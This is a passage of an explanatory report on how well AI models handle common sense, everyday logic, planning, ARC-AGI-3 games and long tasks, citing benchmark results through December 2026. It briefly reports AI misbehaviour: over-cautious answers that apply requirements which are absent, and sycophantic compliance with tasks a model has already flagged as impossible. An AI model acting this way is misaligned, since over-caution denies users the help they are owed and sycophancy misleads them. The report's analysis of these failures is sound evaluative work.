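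Common sense is also hard to test because once researchers publish a question and its answer, both can end up in the next model's training data.

### From Winograd schemas to HellaSwag

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair in 1972. This is the best-known example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
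- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so to tell which is meant, a reader has to know that an object fits only inside something bigger. A program that always picks the trophy gets half the answers right.

In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly. By 2019, a fine-tuned language model was right about 90% of the time on the standard set of 273 questions. One way to answer such a question with a language model is to replace "it" with each noun in turn and pick the sentence to which the model gives the higher probability.

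Two larger tests appeared that year. WinoGrande has about 44,000 problems of the same type, filtered to remove those that a program could solve from word associations. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. The wrong endings were generated by software and selected because they fooled the models of the day. People scored over 95%, while the best model scored less than 50%. Four years later GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande, where people had scored 94%.

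These scores are weaker evidence of common sense than they look. Ernest Davis, who had worked with Levesque on the Winograd test, reviewed 139 common-sense benchmarks in 2023. He found that many contained faulty questions and that large areas of common sense had no test.

In 2025 Pavel Chizhov and colleagues re-examined HellaSwag and found typos, ungrammatical sentences and questions with several equally good endings. When they removed the scene or replaced it with meaningless text, more than 65% of the models' answers stayed the same. With no scene to match, the models must often have chosen the ending that read best by itself. This also casts doubt on whether the three points that InstructGPT lost on HellaSwag after training on human feedback reflect a loss of common sense.

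### BrainBench

Tang (March 2026) built *BrainBench*, a benchmark of 100 questions in 20 categories, around mistakes that models were known to make. In one question, the user's internet connection is down, and the choice is between googling a fix and calling the provider. Other categories cover sarcasm, stereotyped assumptions (such as that a surgeon is a man) and what a person can see from a particular spot. Tang gave the questions to eight models without further instructions, and another model judged the answers.

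| Model | Answers correct (%) | Questions right in every run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 27 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7 | 24 |

The gap between the two columns runs from 6 to 16 points. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results count 300 answers per model, which is consistent with three runs of 100 questions. If there were three runs, Haiku 4.5 must have answered at least 25 questions correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. The best model was more consistent, but it got at least seven questions wrong every time. All eight models got the same three questions wrong and the same ten right in every run.

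Extended thinking, the models' reasoning mode, raised scores by only about three points and seemed to lower them in some categories. For example, GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on questions about simple physics, which Tang attributes to overthinking. But each category has only five questions, so this drop amounts to four answers out of fifteen. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score by only 2.6 points, so the mistakes do not depend much on English wording.

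One of the hardest categories was about objects that have to be in a certain place. In one of its questions, a customer has to return a rental car to an agency just across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The customer has to drive, because the car must get to the agency too. The words "just across the street" mislead the model because, in most text about such a short trip, walking is the sensible choice, since it is quicker and saves fuel. A model that relies on the distance will answer "walk", and may add reasons that would be good for any other errand.

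The eight models averaged 40% on this category, which Tang calls near chance. GPT-4o never gave a right answer. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so GPT-4o's score of zero means that something reliably drew it to the wrong answer.

Tang designed every question to be trivially easy for people, but did not test any people. BrainBench therefore has no human baseline.

### The pull of a short distance

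The rental-car question resembles one that a user posted on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. The user wanted to wash a car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said "walk". AI sceptics took such answers as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*.

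Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also put this question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them answered "drive". The testers had expected a higher share, but people still did better than 48 of the 53 models. GPT-5 did about as well as people, answering correctly seven times out of ten. In Opper AI's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

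In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly distance affects the answer. They compared the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is right if the shop is near. A model that took into account that the car must be at the car wash would have answered "drive" at every distance when asked about the car wash.

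The models' preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance along much the same curve as for coffee. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, as if the car wash were an ordinary errand a little further away. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking, by odds of between about 9 to 1 and about a million to 1. They switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

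The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, said "drive" at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as those of the other six. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. A benchmark that counted correct answers would therefore have overstated its common sense.

To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model that always says "drive" gets one version right and the other wrong, just as a program that always picks the trophy gets half of a Winograd pair right. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four out of five people agreed on the answer to each version.

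The table shows how often people and some of the ten models chose the action that the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving. A perfect score is 100. The last column is the difference between the two versions, calculated before rounding.

| | Requirement applies (%) | Requirement removed (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| People | 96 | 10 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
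| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |

All ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it was over-cautious in 18% of the cases without one. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart as well as people did. The human figures overstate how well people do, because the researchers chose pairs on which people agreed.

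The models still did badly on questions of the car-wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. They chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of requirement, and GPT-5.4 scored only 47%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time on average. These results come from versions of the models available in July 2026, several months after the original question had spread.

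### Everyday logic and textbook logic

Common sense also covers what people take to follow from a remark. In October 2026, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues compared these everyday inferences with the rules of textbook logic in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* They wrote 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference, and asked models whether the conclusion followed from the premise, with yes, no and undetermined as the possible answers. The table's last two columns show how often the answers for each pattern matched the everyday judgement. The non-reasoning models were instructed to work step by step.

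| Example of the pattern | Textbook logic | Everyday judgement | Reasoning models (%) | Non-reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and if it rains the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Yes | No | 12.5 | 50 |
| 2 + 2 is not 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | Yes | No | 1.3 | 40 |
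| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | No | Yes | 36.3 | 80 |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | No | Yes | 2.5 | 41.7 |

The textbook answers look odd because words like "or" and "if" have a narrower meaning in logic than in everyday speech. "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so anyone who tells the truth has met the demand to "tell the truth or lie". "If A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. In the standard logic of permission, "you may have cake or fruit" would be true even if only fruit were allowed.

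Where everyday and textbook logic agreed, the reasoning models were right every time. Where they differed, the models did much worse and usually gave the textbook answer. Two of the reasoning models can be compared more closely with non-reasoning models built from the same base model. On conclusions that are valid but sound wrong, the ordinary Qwen3 model matched everyday judgement 67% of the time and the reasoning version 2.5%. The ordinary Olmo model matched it 42.5% of the time and the reasoning version 22.5%.

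This suggests that training for reasoning strengthened the tendency to give textbook answers, which would make sense if that training consisted largely of mathematics and code. Non-reasoning models also had this tendency. When they answered without working step by step, they matched everyday judgement on only 3% of the problems like the one about telling the truth.

Some of these answers also reflect a reasonable reading of the question, because asking whether one statement "follows from" another sounds like an exercise in logic. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to go by what people would naturally infer, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with everyday judgement on the disputed patterns rose from 9% to 49%, and the Qwen3 reasoning model's rose from 28% to 76%. So the models could often give the everyday answer but did not do so by default. Both models followed the instruction to use formal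 logic far more reliably, giving the textbook answer at least 97% of the time.

The everyday answers are less certain than the textbook ones. The researchers took them from the literature on logic and linguistics and did not check them against the judgements of a large number of people. Some people would surely hesitate to say that "it might not be raining" follows from "it might be raining". The study also covered only open models, which were well behind the leading ones by October 2026.

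### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that answers "walk" may not have learned that the car has to be at the car wash, may have learned it but failed to use it, or may have interpreted the question differently from the person who wrote it.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) tried to test whether models lack knowledge or fail to use it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water or carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not then give a plan. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model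 had failed. But the models did worse when a question contained more numbers, which fits the idea that prominent details make models overlook the unstated fact.

Claude Opus 4.7 missed the problem completely in 31% of its answers and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 in 29%. But GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and still went along with the request in 44% of its answers, compared with 13.5% for Opus 4.7. GLM-5.1's low score was therefore mostly due to this compliance rather than a lack of relevant knowledge. Such compliance is a form of sycophancy, which human feedback can make worse.

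Wu and colleagues then took answers of this kind from four models and asked the models again, either without the misleading task or with the problem pointed out. Over 90% of the new answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't use it. The experiment only partly supports this, because it left out the answers in which a model had noticed nothing, which are the ones where the model might have lacked the knowledge.

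Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models of early 2025, describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves while trying to solve a sliding puzzle, and pieces vanished from the board. When the author first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle again, it wrote a program and found the correct 15-move solution.

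The survey of reasoning failures by Song and colleagues reports that models often stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed, which would explain this. Some researchers blame next-token prediction for rewarding the completion of familiar patterns. People make the same mistake, as the essay's author did when he or she decided to play video games during a power cut.

If a model has the knowledge, a better prompt should bring it out. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured prompt got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to say "drive" in all 100 trials. But when the same prompt was part of a longer set of instructions, the model did so in at most 30% of trials.

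Wu and colleagues also raised scores substantially by telling models to check first whether a task was possible. But every task in their benchmark was impossible, so a prompt that made a model suspicious of everything would also have raised its score. Li and colleagues, who could check for this with their pairs, tried three prompts on each of four models. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved the model's ability to tell the two versions in a pair apart, by about four points. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine that the main resource was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent requirements 31 points more often. Evidently, it is much easier to make a model more cautious than more discerning.

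The remaining explanation is that the question is odd. Few adults would ask whether to walk to a car wash, so a listener might assume that the car is already there, or that the person wants to check the queue first. This could explain some of the "walk" answers from people. It fits the models less well, because the reasons in their answers are usually about the distance. GPT-5.4 Mini's answer to Opper AI, for instance, was that walking was simpler and quicker overall. Models' explanations of their own reasoning are weak evidence, but the distance curves support them here. Odd wording also can't explain the failures on CORE-100, where people agreed on the answers.

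The best explanation for failures on questions like the car wash, then, is that models don't use knowledge they have. Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for failures on BrainBench's questions about what someone can see from a certain place. The models averaged 40% on these too, and extended thinking made little difference. These questions require the kind of spatial knowledge that LeCun thinks text leaves out.

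### Human mistakes and published examples

Defenders of the models reply that people also fail trick questions. This is a good reply for the original car-wash question, which more than a quarter of the people tested got wrong and on which GPT-5 did about as well as the average person. It is weaker for CORE-100, where people rarely missed the requirement and GPT-5.4 missed it in about half of the car-wash-type questions. Also, someone who answers the quiz question wrong would hardly ever set off for the car wash without the car. A model working as an agent might notice the missing car too, but these benchmarks only test its advice.

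Another reply is that developers soon fix each published failure. The essay on surprising failures accepts that AI companies might fix its examples after reading about them, but says this would provide "zero evidence" that the models can reach AGI. In one example, Claude was helping to write a story in which a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket. Later in the scene, Claude described her touching the object in her pocket. A developer could easily train a model on stories about jackets, but the essay's author argues that the model's other training should have been enough, and that a generally intelligent system has to cope with situations nobody has prepared it for.

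This is right about the published examples, since a model that now answers "drive" to the car wash question may only have learned the answer to a famous question. But recent models have also improved across 1,145 questions that were new when the researchers tested them, and fixing one example at a time can't explain that. On BrainBench, OpenAI's models went from 39.7% with GPT-4o to 70.7% with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the impossible tasks 44.5% of the time, and Opus 4.7, released two months later, passed them 54.8% of the time.

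A critic can still object that the new questions resemble the old ones. Tang took the categories for BrainBench partly from published collections of AI failures, and developers may have trained their models on similar material. To meet this objection, researchers would need to invent new kinds of question, keep them private, pair each with a version in which the hidden fact doesn't matter, and also give them to people. CORE-100 includes such pairs and was given to people, but it grew out of the car-wash question and its contents are now public. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the strongest models of December 2026 still make such mistakes.

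## Self-directed reasoning: exploring, setting goals, planning and checking one's own work

Models might have avoided many of these common-sense mistakes by checking their answers before giving them. Checking is one part of self-directed reasoning, along with planning, exploring unfamiliar situations, setting goals and keeping a long task on course. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, and models have improved more at some than at others.

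### Checking answers

In 2023 many researchers hoped that models could improve their answers when asked to review them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, looked for problems with its answer and then answered again, without being told whether its first answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

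| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school word problems | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school word problems | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An instruction to find problems implies that there are some, so a model that human feedback has made agreeable may report problems even in a correct answer.

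Some earlier studies had found that self-correction helped, but they had stopped the process as soon as the answer matched the answer key. With this procedure, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have helped almost as much. Each question had five options, so guessing among the remaining ones after each wrong answer would have raised the score to about 88% after two more tries.

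Training can change the behavior that Huang and colleagues observed when they prompted models. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for improving between its first and second attempts at mathematics problems. Before this training, a second attempt lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. After training, a second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, with wrong answers corrected on 5.8% of the problems and right answers made wrong on 1.4%.

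Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about one in ten to one in seven.

Reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 2025 with rewards for correct answers and the right format, the model began going back over its earlier steps without having been shown examples of this. Rewarding correct answers therefore produced some self-checking, which counts against the critics' second step, at least in its repaired form.

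This checking has caught calculation errors more reliably than mistaken assumptions, which may be why the reasoning mode helped so little on BrainBench. For example, a model can recheck its comparison of walking and driving several times without accounting for where the car is.

### Planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models cannot plan. His group's best-known test is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. A program can check every step of a proposed plan, and conventional planning software solves these problems easily. The group also uses Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but renames the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast".

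Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 produced a correct plan for 34% of the ordinary problems and 4% of those disguised with the names changed. Changing the names doesn't affect conventional software, so the drop suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording.

A year later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and about 24% of longer problems that needed at least 20 steps. It labelled 27% of a set of impossible problems as impossible and often gave plans for the others.

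Kambhampati proposes pairing a language model with an outside verifier. The model generates a plan, the verifier reports any errors, and the model tries again. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), his group tested whether GPT-4 could serve as its own verifier. On 100 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 solved 40 without any critique, 55 when it criticised its own plans and 88 when an exact verifier checked them. As a critic, GPT-4 approved 38 of 45 wrong plans.

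Language models can now plan. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models tasks based on an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. All the models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the tasks, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

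The case for outside verifiers has held up better. The agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof had a proof checker, and coding agents run tests. Defenders can reply that a programmer who writes a test, runs it and fixes the bug is directing the work, so an agent that does this unprompted should count as directing its work too. But this reply only applies where a test exists. Elsewhere a model has to rely on its own judgement or a person's, and GPT-4's record as a critic shows how badly a model's judgement can fail. The leading models of 2026 are probably much better critics, but results on puzzles with exact verifiers don't show how much better they are at judging business plans.

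### Games without instructions

In Blocksworld, the planner knows the rules and the goal from the start. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests have gradually removed this information. They are meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how he defines intelligence.

The first version, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The second version, from March 2025, uses the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the third version. Chollet co-founded the foundation.

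Simply training language models on more text did little to raise their scores on the first version of the ARC benchmark. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the 2020 contest with about 20%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), language models first made real progress with OpenAI's o1 and o3. On the second version, the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, according to the same report, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

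The Foundation suspects that some models were trained extensively on similar puzzles. Its prompt to Gemini 3 contained only grids of numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the successful solutions.

ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, uses games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on what the player learned earlier. For example, a player might press a key and see a small square move left, then find that the square stops at some shapes and pushes others. The player then has to guess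 what arrangement would complete the level, test the guess and revise it if nothing happens.

To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program that solved two of them could be at most half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

### How the scoring works

A player could eventually win some levels by trying everything, so the score depends on the number of actions. Thinking doesn't count as an action. For each level,

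level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline. This is the form that *VISTA* (2026) takes from the official scoring software. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 2 having twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times the weight, and so on.

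Here is a made-up game with three levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted average is (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6 = 0.275, so the agent scores 27.5%. If it had also finished the third level in 30 actions, it would have scored 77.5%. A second limit stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. If it finishes only the first two of these three levels, its score can't exceed (1 + 2)/6, or 50%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

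The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, which excludes anyone who gave up. A typical member of the public would therefore score well below 100%.

### Scores from March to December 2026

At launch, no leading model scored above about 0.5%. If each game had six levels, a model that finished only the first level of every game at human speed would have scored about 5%, so the models were failing even the tutorial levels. The table shows later scores on games developers had not seen. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features the developer built for the model.

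| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the December scores, from results the Foundation released on December 4. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%.

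Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the like-for-like comparison given in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This is a very large improvement for about two months. Many news stories instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

Before the launch, the Foundation expected people to be more efficient than AI even at games an AI could finish. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

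Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It kept a compact record of each game, including where objects were, what each control did and the order of the moves it planned. In one note, it recorded the player's coordinates and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate test in which it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and patrols as it discovered them, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra built a world model and planned with it here, which LeCun argues language models can't do, though he might not count a reasoning model with a code interpreter as a pure language model.

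Astra needed fewer actions in each game than people did, but its reasoning cost much more. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas the Foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar games. Developers have had sample games since 2025, and the Foundation's suspicion about the earlier puzzles could apply to these games too. The hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones, so practice is a less likely explanation for a score near 100%, but it remains possible.

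### Whether the memory belongs to the model

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% makes it unclear how much of an agent's ability comes from the model. The Foundation first took a strict view, stating in *ARC-AGI-3* that a future AGI won't need outside help built for a particular task. The paper cites a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, Opus scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited some games, so part of the credit belonged to the people who wrote it.

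OpenAI objected that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company wrote that it was puzzled that Sol did so badly, since the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains the two causes OpenAI found. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol's input included its past actions and a short note, but not the plan behind each action. The harness also removed the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

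OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and compressed old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly and have to work everything out again.

According to Noqta, a technology company's blog, Chollet has since ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that any customer can use. This distinction seems right. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, and under its testing policy models get no extra tools by default.

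It matters most whether the model or a person supplies the harness's content. If a harness tells the model to look for walls, keys and enemies, a person has done some of the exploring. But when it only stores what the model has seen and thought, the ideas are still the model's, just as the deductions in a detective's notebook are still the detective's. By this test, the 99.9% is a fair measure of how well Astra directs itself within a game. The 62.7% also reflects a real but different skill, which is choosing what to write down when it is about to forget everything else.

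Astra's scores at lower reasoning settings support this. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. If that setting left little private reasoning to preserve, most of the gain must have come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

But Sol still scored only 38.3% with OpenAI's improved harness, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra comes from the models rather than from memory.

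Other harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude models, this scored about 99% on the public games without any change to the models' weights. But people had chosen this approach, which they modelled on how physicists work, and the team reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result.

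In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics processor. The agent tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. Frieder credits the combination of many engineering choices rather than any single one. An open model can therefore explore quite well with a good design around it, but it is hard to say how much of the self-direction comes from the model rather than the design.

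All this memory concerns a single game. The next section discusses the separate question of whether a model gets better at its work over months.

### Tasks that take hours

Most of these games take a person only a few minutes. METR measures how well agents carry out longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took from a few seconds to many hours. They gave the same tasks to models and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to how long the task took people. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. This uses human time as a measure of difficulty, and the agent itself may take much more or less time.

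Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain (6 to 98 hours) because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model. Stronger models have appeared since, so 14.5 hours is best read as a rough lower bound for the best models in December 2026.

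A 50% chance of success is too low for most work. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete at other success rates. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. An agent with a horizon of 14.5 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 13 minutes.

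The formula doesn't fit every model. For Opus 4.5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The model failed more short tasks than the formula predicts from its success on long ones. It may have often recovered from its mistakes on long tasks, or some tasks of any length may have needed a skill it lacked. We can't distinguish these explanations from the overall curve.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and usually automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, which had features such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The time horizon therefore measures how well an agent pursues a goal that someone else has specified precisely.

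### Given goals and chosen goals

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests and describes it as drawing on an agent's "own intrinsic drive". But the designers decided in advance what counts as winning, and the prompt used at launch included the sentence "Your goal is to win." Discovering a goal is harder than following instructions, but the player doesn't have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing. Similarly, in the mathematics of 2026, people chose the famous problems and the agents chose their own intermediate steps.

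Research provides better evidence, because much of the skill lies in choosing a question. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had more than 100 researchers write or review ideas for studies of language models. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas more novel than experts' ideas, with scores of 5.6 and 4.8 out of 10. But only about 200 of the model's 4,000 ideas were distinct.

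In a follow-up by the same researchers, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. The model was better at proposing projects that looked worthwhile than ones that turned out to be. This resembles Karpathy's complaint about Go positions that look good but lose. However, the model dates from 2024, and the experiment would need repeating with current models.

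In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its own AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If the figure is roughly right, Claude was directing a substantial amount of skilled work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't direct their own reasoning at all.

But the ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and they may be generous or apply the word "led" inconsistently. The increase is more informative than the level, provided the rating method stayed the same. People also supervised the work, and a person may have decided that a project was worth doing even when a model led it by choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. The estimate is therefore better evidence that models can direct a project than that they can decide which projects are worth doing.

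A more direct approach is to give an agent no task, as Szeider (2025) did in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, with 18 runs of agents built on six models. The agents had lasting memory and could keep working. Some started projects and carried them through several stages, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and others wrote about their own nature. Several models did the same kind of thing in every run.

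These agents did set themselves tasks, so the San Diego scholars' description of a model that waits for a question doesn't fit every setup. But the consistency suggests habits left by training, and nobody measured whether the projects were useful. The results therefore fall short of Ma and colleagues' standard, which requires an agent to generate tasks from a system of values. A person's interests also come partly from upbringing, so the origin of these habits doesn't settle whether they reflect values. An agent would provide stronger evidence if it could explain why one project was worth more than another, and drop a project when the reasons for it no longer held.

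One possible test would give models and researchers the same budget and a broad field, let each choose a problem, and have experts judge the results a year later without knowing who chose each problem. ARC Prize's planned fourth benchmark, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, is narrower and will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas.

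## Learning from experience after training

Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 had to last for only one game, whereas a good employee remembers last month's corrections and gets better at the job over years. Continual learning means acquiring such lasting knowledge and skill after the main training has ended. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see its absence as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest.

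### What happens to a correction

Suppose an agent writes quarterly sales reports for a company whose financial year starts in April. In its first draft, it treats January to March as the first quarter. The user replies that the first quarter runs from April to June, except in reports for the American parent company, which uses calendar years.

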